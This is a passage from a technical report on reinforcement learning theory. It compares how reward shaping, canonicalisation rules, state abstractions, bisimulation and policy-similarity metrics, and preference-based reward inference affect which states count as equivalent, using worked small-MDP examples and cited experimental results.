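c(R)(s,a,s') = r(s,a) − V^π(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V^π(s').

The sum runs over all possible successors, so the result does not depend on which one occurs. This result is the advantage relative to π, mentioned earlier with the newsvendor. Shaping lowers V^π by Φ, so its effects cancel, and averaging over successors removes S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues note that V^π could come from a different environment where it is easy to compute. Using such a V^π still removes shaping but not, in general, S'-redistribution, as EPIC's imaginary world illustrates.

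Their main test used 49,152 generated pairs of rewards for random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. It measured how well each distance predicted regret, the return lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. Levelling with a uniformly random policy gave a correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. This is decent evidence for levelling as a way to compare rewards, but the test did not involve merging states.

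For states, the result depends heavily on the choice of π. If π has the same action probabilities in every state, as a uniformly random policy does, levelling gives exactly the advantage partition. Levelling gives the same result for all shaped versions of a reward, so we can start from A*. For each action, two states in the same advantage class have the same A* and the same chances of reaching each class. Since π also has the same action probabilities in both, they have the same V^π. The potential is therefore constant on each advantage class, and by the earlier rule it splits none of them. It cannot merge any either, because the advantage partition is already the coarsest that shaping can reach.

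In the five-state example, the random policy has a value of 2/3 in p and q and 8/3 in h. Levelling gives all three states the pair (1/3, −1/3). State k gets (1, −1), and g gets (0, 0).

Putting rewards in a standard form is useful because it gives the same partition of states as shaping with V* without solving the problem first. It only requires evaluating a policy that picks actions at random.

A policy that acts differently in equivalent states gives a different result. Suppose π goes in every state except q, where it stays. Its value is 1 in p and 0 in q, so levelling gives p the pair (0, −1/2) and q the pair (1, 0). The two states had identical rewards and prospects, but levelling with this policy separates them. Skalse and colleagues allow any policy, which causes no problem when the aim is to compare rewards.

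The optimal advantage A* meets two of their three conditions for a canonicalisation function but fails linearity, which would require the standard form of −R to be minus that of R. Optimal advantages are never positive, so this could hold only if they were all zero. Someone comparing states has no obvious need for linearity and could use A* anyway.

Using A* also avoids a problem that the random policy causes when actions with different names can be matched. Suppose all actions in s and t end the episode. State s has two copies of a good action and one bad action, with advantages 0, 0 and −1, while t has one good action and two copies of the bad one, with advantages 0, −1 and −1. Under the looser equivalence of Taylor and colleagues, s and t match. But the random policy earns −1/3 in s and −2/3 in t, so levelling turns the rewards into (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The states no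 longer match, only because s duplicates the good action and t duplicates the bad one.

Levelling also relies on accurate values. For large problems, Skalse and colleagues suggest estimating V^π with a neural network. Errors in the estimate act as an additional potential. If the estimates are within 0.01 of the true values and γ is 0.95, the earlier bound allows distances between states to shift by as much as 0.78. In a test on a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct answer was 0. Their estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the rewards were still in a sensible order. But bisimulation depends on exact equality, which noise of this kind would destroy.

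### The smallest reward

Jenner and colleagues take another route, which uses only possible transitions and never leaves the class of shaped versions. Give every transition equal weight, and define the divergence of a reward at s as

(sum of the rewards on transitions out of s) − γ × (sum of the rewards on transitions into s).

They prove that among all shaped versions of a reward, exactly one has zero divergence in every state. This version also has the smallest sum of squared rewards. Raising the potential of a state s by a tiny amount δ lowers every reward for leaving s by δ and raises every reward for entering s by γδ, so the sum of squares changes by about −2δ times the divergence at s. At the minimum, no such change can reduce the sum, so the divergence must be zero.

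Skalse and Abate extend the same least-squares principle to cover S'-redistribution and use it for their standard distance between rewards. They chose it because it makes proofs easier, and they call the choice "not very consequential". This is right for comparing rewards, because they prove that any two *STARC* distances agree up to constant factors, so two rewards at distance zero under one are at distance zero under all of them.

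That reasoning does not carry over to states. Consider four states with γ = 1/2:

- In s₁ and in s₂, action a leads to z with reward 0, and action b leads to z with reward −1.
- In z, both actions lead back to z with reward 0.
- In v, action a leads to s₁ and action b leads to z, both with reward 0.

States s₁ and s₂ have the same rewards and the same successors, so they are bisimilar. We treat z as an ordinary state and look for the smallest shaped version. Nothing leads to s₂, so for zero divergence its two rewards must sum to zero. Both actions in s₂ lead to the same state, so shaping shifts both rewards by the same amount and they stay 1 apart, which means they must be 1/2 and −1/2.

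In the smallest version, the transition from v to s₁ has reward −1/9. The two rewards of s₁ must therefore sum to ½·(−1/9) = −1/18, and they too stay 1 apart, so they are 17/36 and −19/36. The potentials that produce this version are −1/2 at s₁, −19/36 at s₂, −1/18 at z and −5/36 at v.

The least-norm rule separates two identical states because an agent can reach one of them from v. Bisimulation depends only on what happens after a state, while divergence also depends on how the agent can get there. Deleting v would make the two states match again, although v does not affect what happens from s₁ or s₂ onwards. Giving the transitions out of v less weight would shrink the gap between the states but not close it.

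The weights must also be chosen, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately leave that choice open. Equal weights seem natural when there are finitely many states, but with continuous states, equal weighting would depend on the coordinates used to describe the states.

Using squares to measure the size of a reward is also a choice. If the size were the sum of absolute values instead, then (0, −1), (1/2, −1/2) and (1, 0) would be equally small for s₂, since the absolute values in each pair add up to 1. Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that the smallest version is not unique under that measure. Such a rule would need a tie-breaker, and the choice of tie-breaker could determine which states match.

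### Where the rules disagree

The table shows the rules applied to the five-state example, with g treated as an ordinary state. Each pair gives the rewards for go and stay, and the EPIC rows leave out the common constant.

| Rule | p | q | h | k | g | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC on the original reward | 1/2, −1/4 | 1/2, −1/4 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | {p,q}, {h}, {k}, {g} |
| EPIC on the averaged reward with Φ(p) = 1 | 1/4, −3/8 | 1/2, −1/4 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | {p}, {q}, {h}, {k}, {g} |
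| Levelling, random policy | 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3, −1/3 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | {p,q,h}, {k}, {g} |
| Levelling, policy that stays only in q | 0, −1/2 | 1, 0 | 0, −1/2 | 0, −3/2 | 0, 0 | {p,h}, {q}, {k}, {g} |
| Least norm | 4/35, −8/35 | 4/35, −8/35 | 4/35, −8/35 | 18/35, −36/35 | 3/7, 3/7 | {p,q,h}, {k}, {g} |

The least-norm rule gives the advantage partition here because the only transition into each of p, q and h is its own stay action. A sixth state that led to p but not to q could make the rule give a different partition, as v did.

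EPIC separates h from p even when applied to the original reward, but this depends on its two distributions, which can be chosen freely. If the action distribution put all its weight on going, m(s) would be the reward for going, which equals V*(s) in this example, and h would be grouped with p and q. Any positive weight on staying keeps h separate.

Rules that give the same partition can still give different distances. Levelling with the random policy gives the same three classes as the least-norm rule. But if we rescale the distances under each rule so that p and k are at distance 1, g is 0.5 from p under levelling and about 0.82 under the least-norm rule. Someone who merges states within 0.6 of p would merge g with p only under levelling.

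The conventionalist can accept all this and still say that a shared convention is better than none, which is true for people who only need to coordinate. But one convention matches p only with q, another matches it only with h, and using them would transfer different values to a new model. Someone who has to defend the resulting match needs a better reason than that everyone used the same rule.

### Coarseness as a reason

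One possible criterion for the standard form is coarseness. Levelling with a policy that acts alike everywhere gives the coarsest partition that any shaped version can have, and a coarser partition means a smaller model to solve. A less practical argument for this choice is that the advantage partition separates two states exactly when every shaped version of the reward does, because shaping with V* merges any two states in the same advantage class. Every version separates k from p, but only some separate h from p, so the advantage partition merges h with p.

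The same argument can also support the opposite conclusion. One could merge two states only when every version merges them, rather than separate them only when every version separates them. Shaping can separate any two non-terminal states, so each of them would then be in its own class. Agreement among all versions therefore supports the coarsest partition if states count as the same by default, and the finest if they count as different by default. Both partitions pass the measurement criterion, so it doesn't favor either.

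The choice between these defaults can depend on what the classes are for. Merging is the sensible default for transferring a policy under the given dynamics, since an agent can treat the states in an advantage class alike without loss, and keeping h apart from p only makes it learn the same thing twice. It is a poor default for transferring values, since it discards the difference in value between h and p, and losing that difference can reduce return when the dynamics change.

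Preferring coarseness is also a choice, but it has a stated purpose. Choosing a reference policy that separates p from q, or weights that separate s₁ from s₂, has no comparable justification. For transferring a policy within fixed dynamics, the best-supported standard form is A* or levelling with a policy that acts the same way in every state.

Coarseness cannot be the only consideration, however, because the optimal-action partition is coarser than the advantage partition, and a reward of zero everywhere gives a coarser one still. Choosing the advantage partition requires a reason to care about how large mistakes are, as well as which actions are mistakes. Staying is worse than the optimal action by 1/2 in p and by 3/2 in k. The two states differ in no other way, so an agent that never stays in either has no need to distinguish them.

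## The view that optimal behaviour should decide

If the aim is only to make an agent behave optimally, we can compare states by their optimal actions and ignore how much any action earns or loses. Going is optimal in p, q, h and k, so these four states would count as the same. Every reward with the same optimal actions groups the states the same way, so it no longer matters whether the engineer saved the original reward column or a shaped one.

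### Five levels of state abstraction

A state abstraction groups states so that an agent can treat each group as one state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts existing abstractions into five types, from those that keep the whole model to those that keep only an optimal action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the five types and applies them to transfer. The table gives the coarsest grouping of each type in the five-state example, under the original reward and under a shaped one.

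| What states in a group share | Original reward | Φ(q) = 1, Φ(h) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions into groups (bisimulation) | {p,q}, {h}, {k}, {g} | {p,h}, {q}, {k}, {g} |
| Action values under every policy | {p,q}, {h}, {k}, {g} | {p,h}, {q}, {k}, {g} |
| Optimal action values Q* | {p,q}, {h}, {k}, {g} | {p,h}, {q}, {k}, {g} |
| An optimal action and its value | {p,q,k}, {h}, {g} | {p,h,k}, {q,g} |
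| An optimal action | {p,q,h,k,g} | {p,q,h,k,g} |

In the second row, "every policy" must mean every policy that behaves the same way in all states of a group. Otherwise, a policy that chooses "stay" in p and "go" in q would separate the two states even though they have identical rewards and prospects.

At the first four levels, states in the same group have the same optimal value. Shaping changes V* to V* − Φ, so it splits any group on which Φ is not constant. It can also merge states by making their values equal. For example, under the shaped reward, going is optimal and worth 0 in both q and g, so the fourth level puts them in the same group. Positive scaling changes none of the five groupings, because equal numbers stay equal.

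Only the last level stays the same under shaping, and it does so under every other optimality-preserving transformation too. It requires one action to be optimal in every state of a group, so g can join the others even though staying is also optimal in g. Unlike the optimal-action partition, it places no condition on transitions.

### Planning with the last level can fail

Planning with an abstraction uses a smaller MDP whose states are groups of the original states and whose rewards and transitions are averages over each group's members. Walsh and colleagues report that an optimal policy for the smaller MDP is also optimal in the original at the first four levels, but may not be at the last.

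Adding a state x to the five-state example shows why. In x, the action stay leads to h and gives no reward, while go leads to p and gives a reward of 1/2. Since h is worth 3 and p is worth 1, stay is worth ½·3 = 3/2 and go is worth ½ + ½·1 = 1, so stay is optimal. If h and p are grouped together, both actions lead to the same group and differ only in their immediate rewards. Go then looks better by 1/2, but an agent that chooses it in x gets 1/2 less than it would by choosing stay.

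Learning has the same problem. According to Walsh and colleagues, Q-learning on the groups finds an optimal policy at the first three levels. At the fourth, the estimates may never settle unless the agent collects its data with a fixed policy, but the actions that look best are optimal either way. At the last level, the estimates can settle on values that make a suboptimal action look best. In x, go will look better than stay whatever value the learner assigns to the merged group.

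The groups can still represent an optimal policy, which is to choose "stay" in x and "go" in every other state, but they don't provide the values a planner needs to find it. Walsh and colleagues suggest that policy search may still work, since it doesn't have to estimate a value for each group.

Every reward with these optimal actions gives the same groups, but planning with those groups succeeds for some of these rewards and fails for others. If we first shape the reward with Φ = V*, each expected reward becomes the optimal advantage. Provided every member of a group has some weight, an action that is optimal in all of them then has an average reward of zero, and an action that is suboptimal in any of them has a negative average. No group can have a value above zero, so the planner always picks an action that is optimal in every member. In x, stay now earns 0 and go earns −1/2. But someone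 who knows V* and the model can find the optimal actions without planning.

Walsh and colleagues also test the levels on transfer. Their algorithm solves several source problems, finds which state variables each abstraction needs, and keeps a variable for the target problem if any source needs it. In their example, a state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Matching Q* requires both positions and the colour, because the colour affects the reward for one of the actions. The fourth level, which matches the optimal action and its value, requires only the two positions. Matching the optimal action alone requires only the horizontal position, but planning in the target with just that variable gives a suboptimal policy. The fourth level therefore gives the smallest model that is still safe for planning. However, a shaping potential that depended on the counter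 would make the counter relevant at this level too, because it would change the value of the optimal action.

### Comparing the actions within a state

One could also compare how good the actions in a state are relative to each other. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study abstractions that may merge states if they agree to within a tolerance ε. One of them, the Boltzmann abstraction, compares the fractions

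e^Q*(s,a) / Σ e^Q*(s,b), summing over all actions b.

It merges two states only if their fractions differ by at most ε for every action. Shaping multiplies the numerator and the denominator by e^−Φ(s), so that factor cancels. In the five-state example, p, q and h all have the fractions 0.62 for going and 0.38 for staying, while k has 0.82 and 0.18. With ε = 0, two states match exactly when they have the same optimal advantages. With a positive ε, scaling the rewards can still change which states merge. Doubling every reward raises the gap between p and k from 0.195 to 0.222, so ε = 0.2 would merge them before the doubling but not after.

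The multinomial abstraction uses the simpler fraction Q*(s,a) / Σ Q*(s,b). Multiplying all action values by a positive constant leaves this fraction unchanged, but adding a constant to them can change it. The fractions are 2/3 and 1/3 in state p and 6/11 and 5/11 in h, but they match after shaping with Φ(h) = 2. The fractions behave like proportions only if no action value is negative. In k, where staying is worth −1/2, they would be 2 and −1. Abel and colleagues rule out negative values by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

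For both abstractions, they bound the return an agent loses by planning in the smaller MDP. With n actions, the bound for the Boltzmann abstraction is

2ε [ n/(1 − γ) + εk + k ] / (1 − γ)².

The constant k comes from an additional assumption that the denominators of the two fractions differ by at most kε. For p and h, the denominators are about 4.4 and 32.3, because h has the higher value. The assumption therefore makes the comparison depend on absolute values again, which the fractions had removed. When ε = 0, the denominators must be equal. Two states with equal fractions and equal denominators have the same Q*, so this case is the third level of the hierarchy.

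When ε is positive, a larger k allows a larger gap between the denominators, but it also loosens the bound. Since kε must be at least the gap, the bound is at least 2/(1 − γ)² times the gap. With γ = 1/2 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2, so the bound is uninformative once the gap reaches 1/4.

A bound that shrinks to zero with ε requires some condition of this kind on values. In the example with x, states p and h have identical Boltzmann fractions, but planning with them merged loses 1/2.

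The proof also replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is accurate only for small x. If we keep the exponential, n/(1 − γ) becomes n·e^(1/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.95, the discount factor in Abel and colleagues' experiments, the term is about 485 million per action instead of 20. Those experiments used only the Q* abstraction, so they provide no evidence that the Boltzmann version works better than its bound suggests.

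### The policy similarity metric

The policy similarity metric mentioned earlier, which Agarwal, Machado and colleagues propose in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, has the form of an on-policy bisimulation metric:

d*(x,y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γW(d*).

Here π* is the optimal policy, and x and y may belong to different MDPs with the same actions. For a finite set of actions, D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If both policies are deterministic, D is 0 when they choose the same action and 1 when they don't. W(d*) compares the states that follow when the agent acts optimally from x and from y. Two states are therefore at distance zero when the optimal actions from both are the same now and at every later step.

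Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing rewards can be too strict. Suppose that in each of two environments the optimal policy takes one action in the first state and a different one in the second, and then the episode ends. Each optimal step earns 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. With γ = 1/2, the bisimulation distance between the two first states is (1 + ½)·3 = 4.5, although they have the same optimal action. The distance from the first state of the low-reward environment to the second state of the high-reward one is only 4, so the metric places states that need different actions closer together than states that need the same action.

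This example is a weaker argument for ignoring rewards than it looks, because dividing all rewards in the second environment by 4 makes the two environments' first states bisimilar without changing the optimal policy. Putting each environment's rewards in a standard form before comparing states would avoid the problem.

Proponents of this view also argue that rewards can fail to distinguish states that require different actions. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, on-policy bisimulation can match a state where the agent should jump with one where it should keep walking. The original bisimulation metric avoids this error because bisimilar states have the same optimal actions.

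### What the transfer bound measures

The main theoretical result concerns an agent in a new environment that copies the optimal action of the closest state in an old one. Let x be the old state closest to the new state y. If the agent starts in y, add up the total variation distances between its copied policy and the optimal one at each step, discounting later steps. The expected sum is at most

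d*(x,y) · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

If the distance is zero, the copied policy is optimal. The sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when d*(x,y) is below 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99 and deterministic environments and policies, the bound is informative only if the optimal actions from x and y agree for at least the first 69 steps.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, on-policy bisimulation cannot provide such a bound. This makes sense because it can match states with different optimal actions. But metrics that compare rewards under every action do give transfer guarantees, such as the bound in the background section. Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* that bounds of this kind are tighter than earlier ones from the standard bisimulation metric.

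The bound of Agarwal and colleagues also limits how often the agent acts wrongly, not how much return it loses. To bound the lost return, we have to multiply their bound by the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause. In the five-state example, staying loses 1/2 in p and 3/2 in k, and an optimality-preserving transformation could raise either loss to 1,000 without changing the policy similarity metric. Someone who expects the agent to make mistakes therefore still needs information from the reward.

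### Ties between optimal actions

If every state has exactly one optimal action, no optimality-preserving transformation changes the policy similarity metric. The equation for d* depends only on π* and the dynamics, which such a transformation leaves unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this equation has only one solution, so the distances are the same for all these rewards, whereas the 0/−1 reward fixes only the partition.

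Agarwal and colleagues assume a unique optimal policy "without loss of generality", but ties can change the distances. In the five-state example, p, q, h and k are at distance zero from each other because the agent goes to g from all of them. Their distance from g depends on what π* does there:

- if it goes, the distance is 0;
- if it stays, the distance is 1;
- if it chooses either action with equal probability, the distance is 1/2.

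All three policies are optimal under the same reward. If π* comes from a training run, shaping may affect which of them the learner finds, and so may change the metric. A fixed rule for ties, such as choosing uniformly among all optimal actions, restores the invariance.

One drawback of the uniform rule is that a distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that copying actions between g and p is safe in only one direction. An agent in g can safely copy the action from p, because going is optimal in both states. But if an agent in p copies a random choice from g, it might stay, which is not optimal in p.

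### The jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues tested their metric in 2021 on a simple video game. The agent sees an image of the screen and moves right or jumps, and it must jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle. It earns 1 per step and a bonus of 100 for reaching the right-hand side. Combining 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights gives 286 tasks, of which 18 were used for training and 268 for testing. The agent learned by imitating optimal trajectories, each with a single jump. A contrastive loss also trained the network to give similar vectors to states that the metric matches across tasks, and different vectors to other states.

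The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. The training tasks were spread out in the wide grid, close together in the narrow grid and randomly chosen in the third. Augmentation means training on randomly altered versions of the images.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Augmentation and on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
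| Augmentation and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |
| Bisimulation transfer, no augmentation | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity, no augmentation | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |

With augmentation, policy similarity did best on every grid, and adding reward-based bisimulation was worse than using augmentation alone. Without augmentation, policy similarity scored 9.3% on the narrow grid, against 17.9% for a method that was given the exact dynamics and rewards of the test tasks, which a real learner would not have. But ordinary regularisation without any metric also scored higher, at 10.2%, so policy similarity did not help on that grid.

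In a further comparison on the wide grid, policy similarity did better than the reward-based metric only when combined with the contrastive loss. With that loss, the agent solved 87.0% of the test tasks using policy similarity and 23.1% using the reward-based metric. When the network instead had to reproduce the metric's distances exactly, as in DBC, the agent solved 17.5% using policy similarity and 41.4% using the reward-based metric.

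### Later comparisons

More recent work has also replaced or dropped the reward term. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, train a simulated four-legged robot in one maze, using recorded data without rewards, and test it in mazes with new layouts. Their method compares state-goal pairs by the actions recorded on the way to the goal. These actions need not be optimal. In a large maze, the method reached the goal in 83.9% of attempts on new layouts. The success rate was 0.0% when they replaced their representation with an earlier one that compares goal-based rewards.

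However, the two methods differ in the normalising term they subtract from their vectors, as well as in the choice between actions and rewards. In a separate test, Abbasfar and colleagues used the earlier method's term in their own method and changed nothing else, and success fell from 66.3% to 0.4%. The normalising term alone might therefore explain much of the failure.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term and compares only transitions. It aims to learn image representations that a planner can later use for any task, and a reward would tie them to one task. The paper acknowledges that reward differences are crucial when bisimulation is used for policy transfer or approximating values. Since all bisimulation distances are zero without rewards, distinctions between states have to come from other parts of the training.

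None of these experiments tests shaping, because none compares rewards that make the same policies optimal. For the jumping task, though, we can work out the effect of one shaping term. We take the optimal policy that moves right after its jump, and let N(s) be the discounted number of jumps it still has to make from s. We then shape the reward with the potential Φ = V* − N, which is zero in terminal states. The V* term makes the reward for each step of this policy zero, and the N term then adds 1 if the step is a jump.

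On-policy bisimulation under this policy compares only the rewards for optimal steps. The reward gap between two states is now 1 if the optimal action is to jump in one and move right in the other, and 0 if the optimal action is the same. This gap is the total variation distance between the policies, so the on-policy bisimulation metric for the shaped reward satisfies the same equation as the policy similarity metric, and the two are identical in this task. With the contrastive loss, a shaping term alone could have raised the reward-based score from 23.1% to 87.0%. The experiment is better evidence against using this task's original reward in an on-policy metric than against using rewards at all.

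With more than two actions, one can assign each action a different number and shape the reward so that every optimal step has a reward equal to its action's number. For deterministic policies, the same pairs of states are then at distance zero under both metrics, but the other distances generally differ.

### Knowing the optimal policy first

Computing the policy similarity metric requires knowing the optimal policy in both environments, but someone who knows the optimal policy in the new environment doesn't need to copy actions from the old one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their copying scheme is impractical for this reason. Their method instead computes the metric between training tasks, where optimal behaviour is known, and relies on the network to generalise to new ones. For the advantage partition, levelling with a random policy avoids the need to solve the problem. No such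 shortcut exists here, because finding an optimal action in every state is the same as solving the problem.

When even the training tasks have no known solution, one can use an approximate policy instead. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting error in d*(x,y) is no larger than the long-term difference between the approximate and optimal policies from x, plus the same difference from y. Like the metric itself, this difference is based on comparing action probabilities now and at later steps.

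They describe this as a bound in terms of the policy's suboptimality, but a policy can be almost optimal in return and still be far from optimal by this measure. If two actions differ in value by 0.001, a policy that always chooses the worse one loses almost no return but disagrees with the optimal policy at every step. An optimality-preserving transformation can create or remove such near-ties. The exact metric is the same for all these rewards, but a learner may find different policies under them and so produce different approximate metrics.

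In an experiment on the jumping task, Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from policies that took the wrong action with probability ε, but still trained the agent to imitate optimal actions. Performance stayed close to its best for ε up to 0.4 and fell at 0.5, where the policy is random. This kind of error is fairly harmless because it shrinks the immediate gap between states with different optimal actions from 1 to 1 − 2ε without changing which states differ. The gap is still 0.2 at ε = 0.4 and reaches zero at 0.5. The experiment did not cover policies that are consistently wrong in some states and right in others, as a partly trained agent's policy often is.

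A test with learned policies is more informative. On six simulated control tasks with distracting background videos, Agarwal and colleagues trained policies with two videos, computed the metric from those policies, and tested the agents on 30 new videos. To make the comparison fair, they also started the agent without the metric from the same policies. Averaged over five seeds, the agent with the metric scored higher on all six tasks, though on some only slightly. On the walking task, it scored 829, compared with 709 for the agent without the metric.

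In *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Chen and Liu (2023) use the agent's current policy in place of the optimal one. They recompute the actions for stored observations with the latest policy and train the encoder to predict sequences of these actions. They assume, on empirical grounds and without proof, that every update moves the policy closer to the optimal one. Because the policy changes during training, the observations that count as similar can change too, even when the reward and the dynamics stay the same.

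## What evidence about preferences can identify

This report has so far assumed that the reward can be written down. In practice, engineers often have to infer it from what people do or from how they judge an agent's behaviour. This creates a new problem for anyone who favours using the reward as given. If two rewards partition the states differently but produce the same data, nobody can tell from the data which states were equivalent under the original reward.

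### When data are sufficient

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. With unlimited data, a learner can narrow the true reward down to the set of rewards that would have produced the same data, but no further. A data source suffices for an application if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same output. Their main application is computing an optimal policy. Here we take the output to be the bisimulation partition and assume that the learner knows the dynamics.

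Some of the sources consist of trajectories, which are infinite paths of states and actions, or of fragments, which are finite pieces of such paths. Whole trajectories begin in an initial state, one where the agent may start, and a state is reachable if some path leads to it from an initial state. In a noisy comparison, a person prefers an option with return G₁ to one with return G₂ with probability

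e^(βG₁) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes similar mistakes when acting, and chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βA*(s,a)). A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

The middle column of the table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues. We derive the last column from them.

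| Data | What the data leave open | Partition the data fix |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values Q* | S'-redistribution | original |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | rewards of impossible transitions | original |
| Returns of whole trajectories | potentials at non-initial states; rewards of unreachable transitions | in general, only the advantage partition of reachable states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potentials, if equal at all initial states; rewards of unreachable transitions | in general, only the advantage partition of reachable states |
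| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | potentials, if equal at all initial states; positive scaling; rewards of unreachable transitions | in general, only the advantage partition of reachable states |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | shaping; S'-redistribution | advantage partition |
| Optimal policy | optimality-preserving transformations | optimal-action partition |

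**Action values and fragments.** As shown earlier, Q* and the dynamics determine the expected reward r(s,a), and therefore the original partition. Noisy comparisons of fragments also determine the reward, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If people prefer the step with probability p, its reward is log(p/(1 − p))/β. Skalse and colleagues attribute the precision of this source to the flexibility of such comparisons. The partition can be identified without the empty fragment, because comparing a step from s with a step from t gives the difference between their rewards.

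As shown earlier, shaping changes the return of an infinite trajectory only through the potential of its first state. Suppose every trajectory starts in the state x from the previous section, where staying leads to h with no reward. The trajectory from x through h to g earns 0 and then 3, for a return of 3/2. After shaping with Φ(h) = 2, it earns 1 and then 1, which is also a return of 3/2. Judgements about whole trajectories therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, although h is bisimilar to p only under the shaped one. If trajectories could start in any state, shaping would leave all these judgements unchanged only if the potential were the same everywhere, so the judgements would identify the original partition.

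For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the ratio between two actions' probabilities determines the difference between their advantages. The best action has an advantage of zero, so the policy determines A*. A maximum-entropy policy leaves exactly the same reward changes undetermined, so it determines the same partition. An optimal policy can identify only which actions are optimal, and it identifies all of them only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each one.

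Preference data that leave the shaping potential free everywhere can show that two states were not bisimilar under the original reward, because shaping never makes states with different advantages bisimilar. These data cannot show that two states were bisimilar unless both are terminal, because shaping can make any other pair non-bisimilar. The same is true of whole-trajectory data whenever at least one of the two states is neither initial nor terminal.

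Removing the noise can make comparisons less informative. Suppose one action earns 10 or 0 with equal chance, another earns 5 for certain, and the episode ends after either action. Noiseless comparisons of single steps show only that people prefer 10 to 5 and 5 to 0. These comparisons would be the same if the certain reward were 7, although the second action would then be better than the first instead of equally good. Noisy comparisons also show how often people prefer 10 to 5, and hence how large the difference is. But when every action has a single certain outcome, noiseless comparisons of fragments determine the original partition, because ties show which steps earn the same reward.

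### Two sources in the five-state example

Suppose β = 1 and people compare taking one step with taking none. They choose the step 50% of the time when it is staying in p, which earns 0, and 73% of the time when it is staying in h, which earns 1. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore distinguish h from p. If the true reward were the shaped one with Φ(q) = 1 and Φ(h) = 2, staying in h would earn 0, and people would choose that step 50% of the time too.

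Suppose instead that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Under both rewards, it goes 62% of the time in p, q and h, 82% in k, and 50% in g. A learner can recover the classes {p,q,h}, {k} and {g} from these data, but cannot tell whether p's original partner was q or h.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. Here, the demonstrations determine A* but leave each state's optimal value, V*, unknown. Suppose the operator from an earlier section would give up at most 2 units of reward to start the agent in h instead of p. Then V*(h) − V*(p) = 2. If the learner has such differences for enough pairs of states, in the same units as the advantages, it knows V*, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. If there are no terminal states, that is enough to recover the original partition.

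### Watching people under different conditions

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much a single maximum-entropy policy π leaves open. For any function v of the states, the reward

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s') + λ log π(a|s)

makes π optimal, where λ is the weight on the bonus for unpredictability. The function v is then the value function, so the policy says nothing about it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar had proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces.

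A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor or different dynamics can remove the ambiguity. A learned reward fits the first demonstrator exactly when it differs from the true reward by w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)w(s') for some function w. It fits the second when the difference has the same form, with another function w̃ and the second demonstrator's γ and P. If it fits both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call the two problems value-distinguishing if this equality forces w or w̃ to be constant. The reward is then known up to an additive constant, which changes neither the partition nor any distance when there are no terminal states. The same algebra applies to Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, with A* in place of λ log π.

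Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test of the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. If only the discount factor differs, the test checks whether a function must be constant when, in each state, its expected next value is the same for every action. The five-state example passes because going leads to g and staying leads back to the same state, so such a function must have the same value in every state as in g.

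Staying loses 1 − γ in state p and 2 − 3γ in state h. At γ = 1/2, both losses are 1/2, so the first demonstrator treats the states alike. A less patient demonstrator with γ = 1/4 loses 3/4 by staying in p and 5/4 in h. If the true rewards in h were 1 and 0, as in the shaped version, this demonstrator would lose 3/4 there too.

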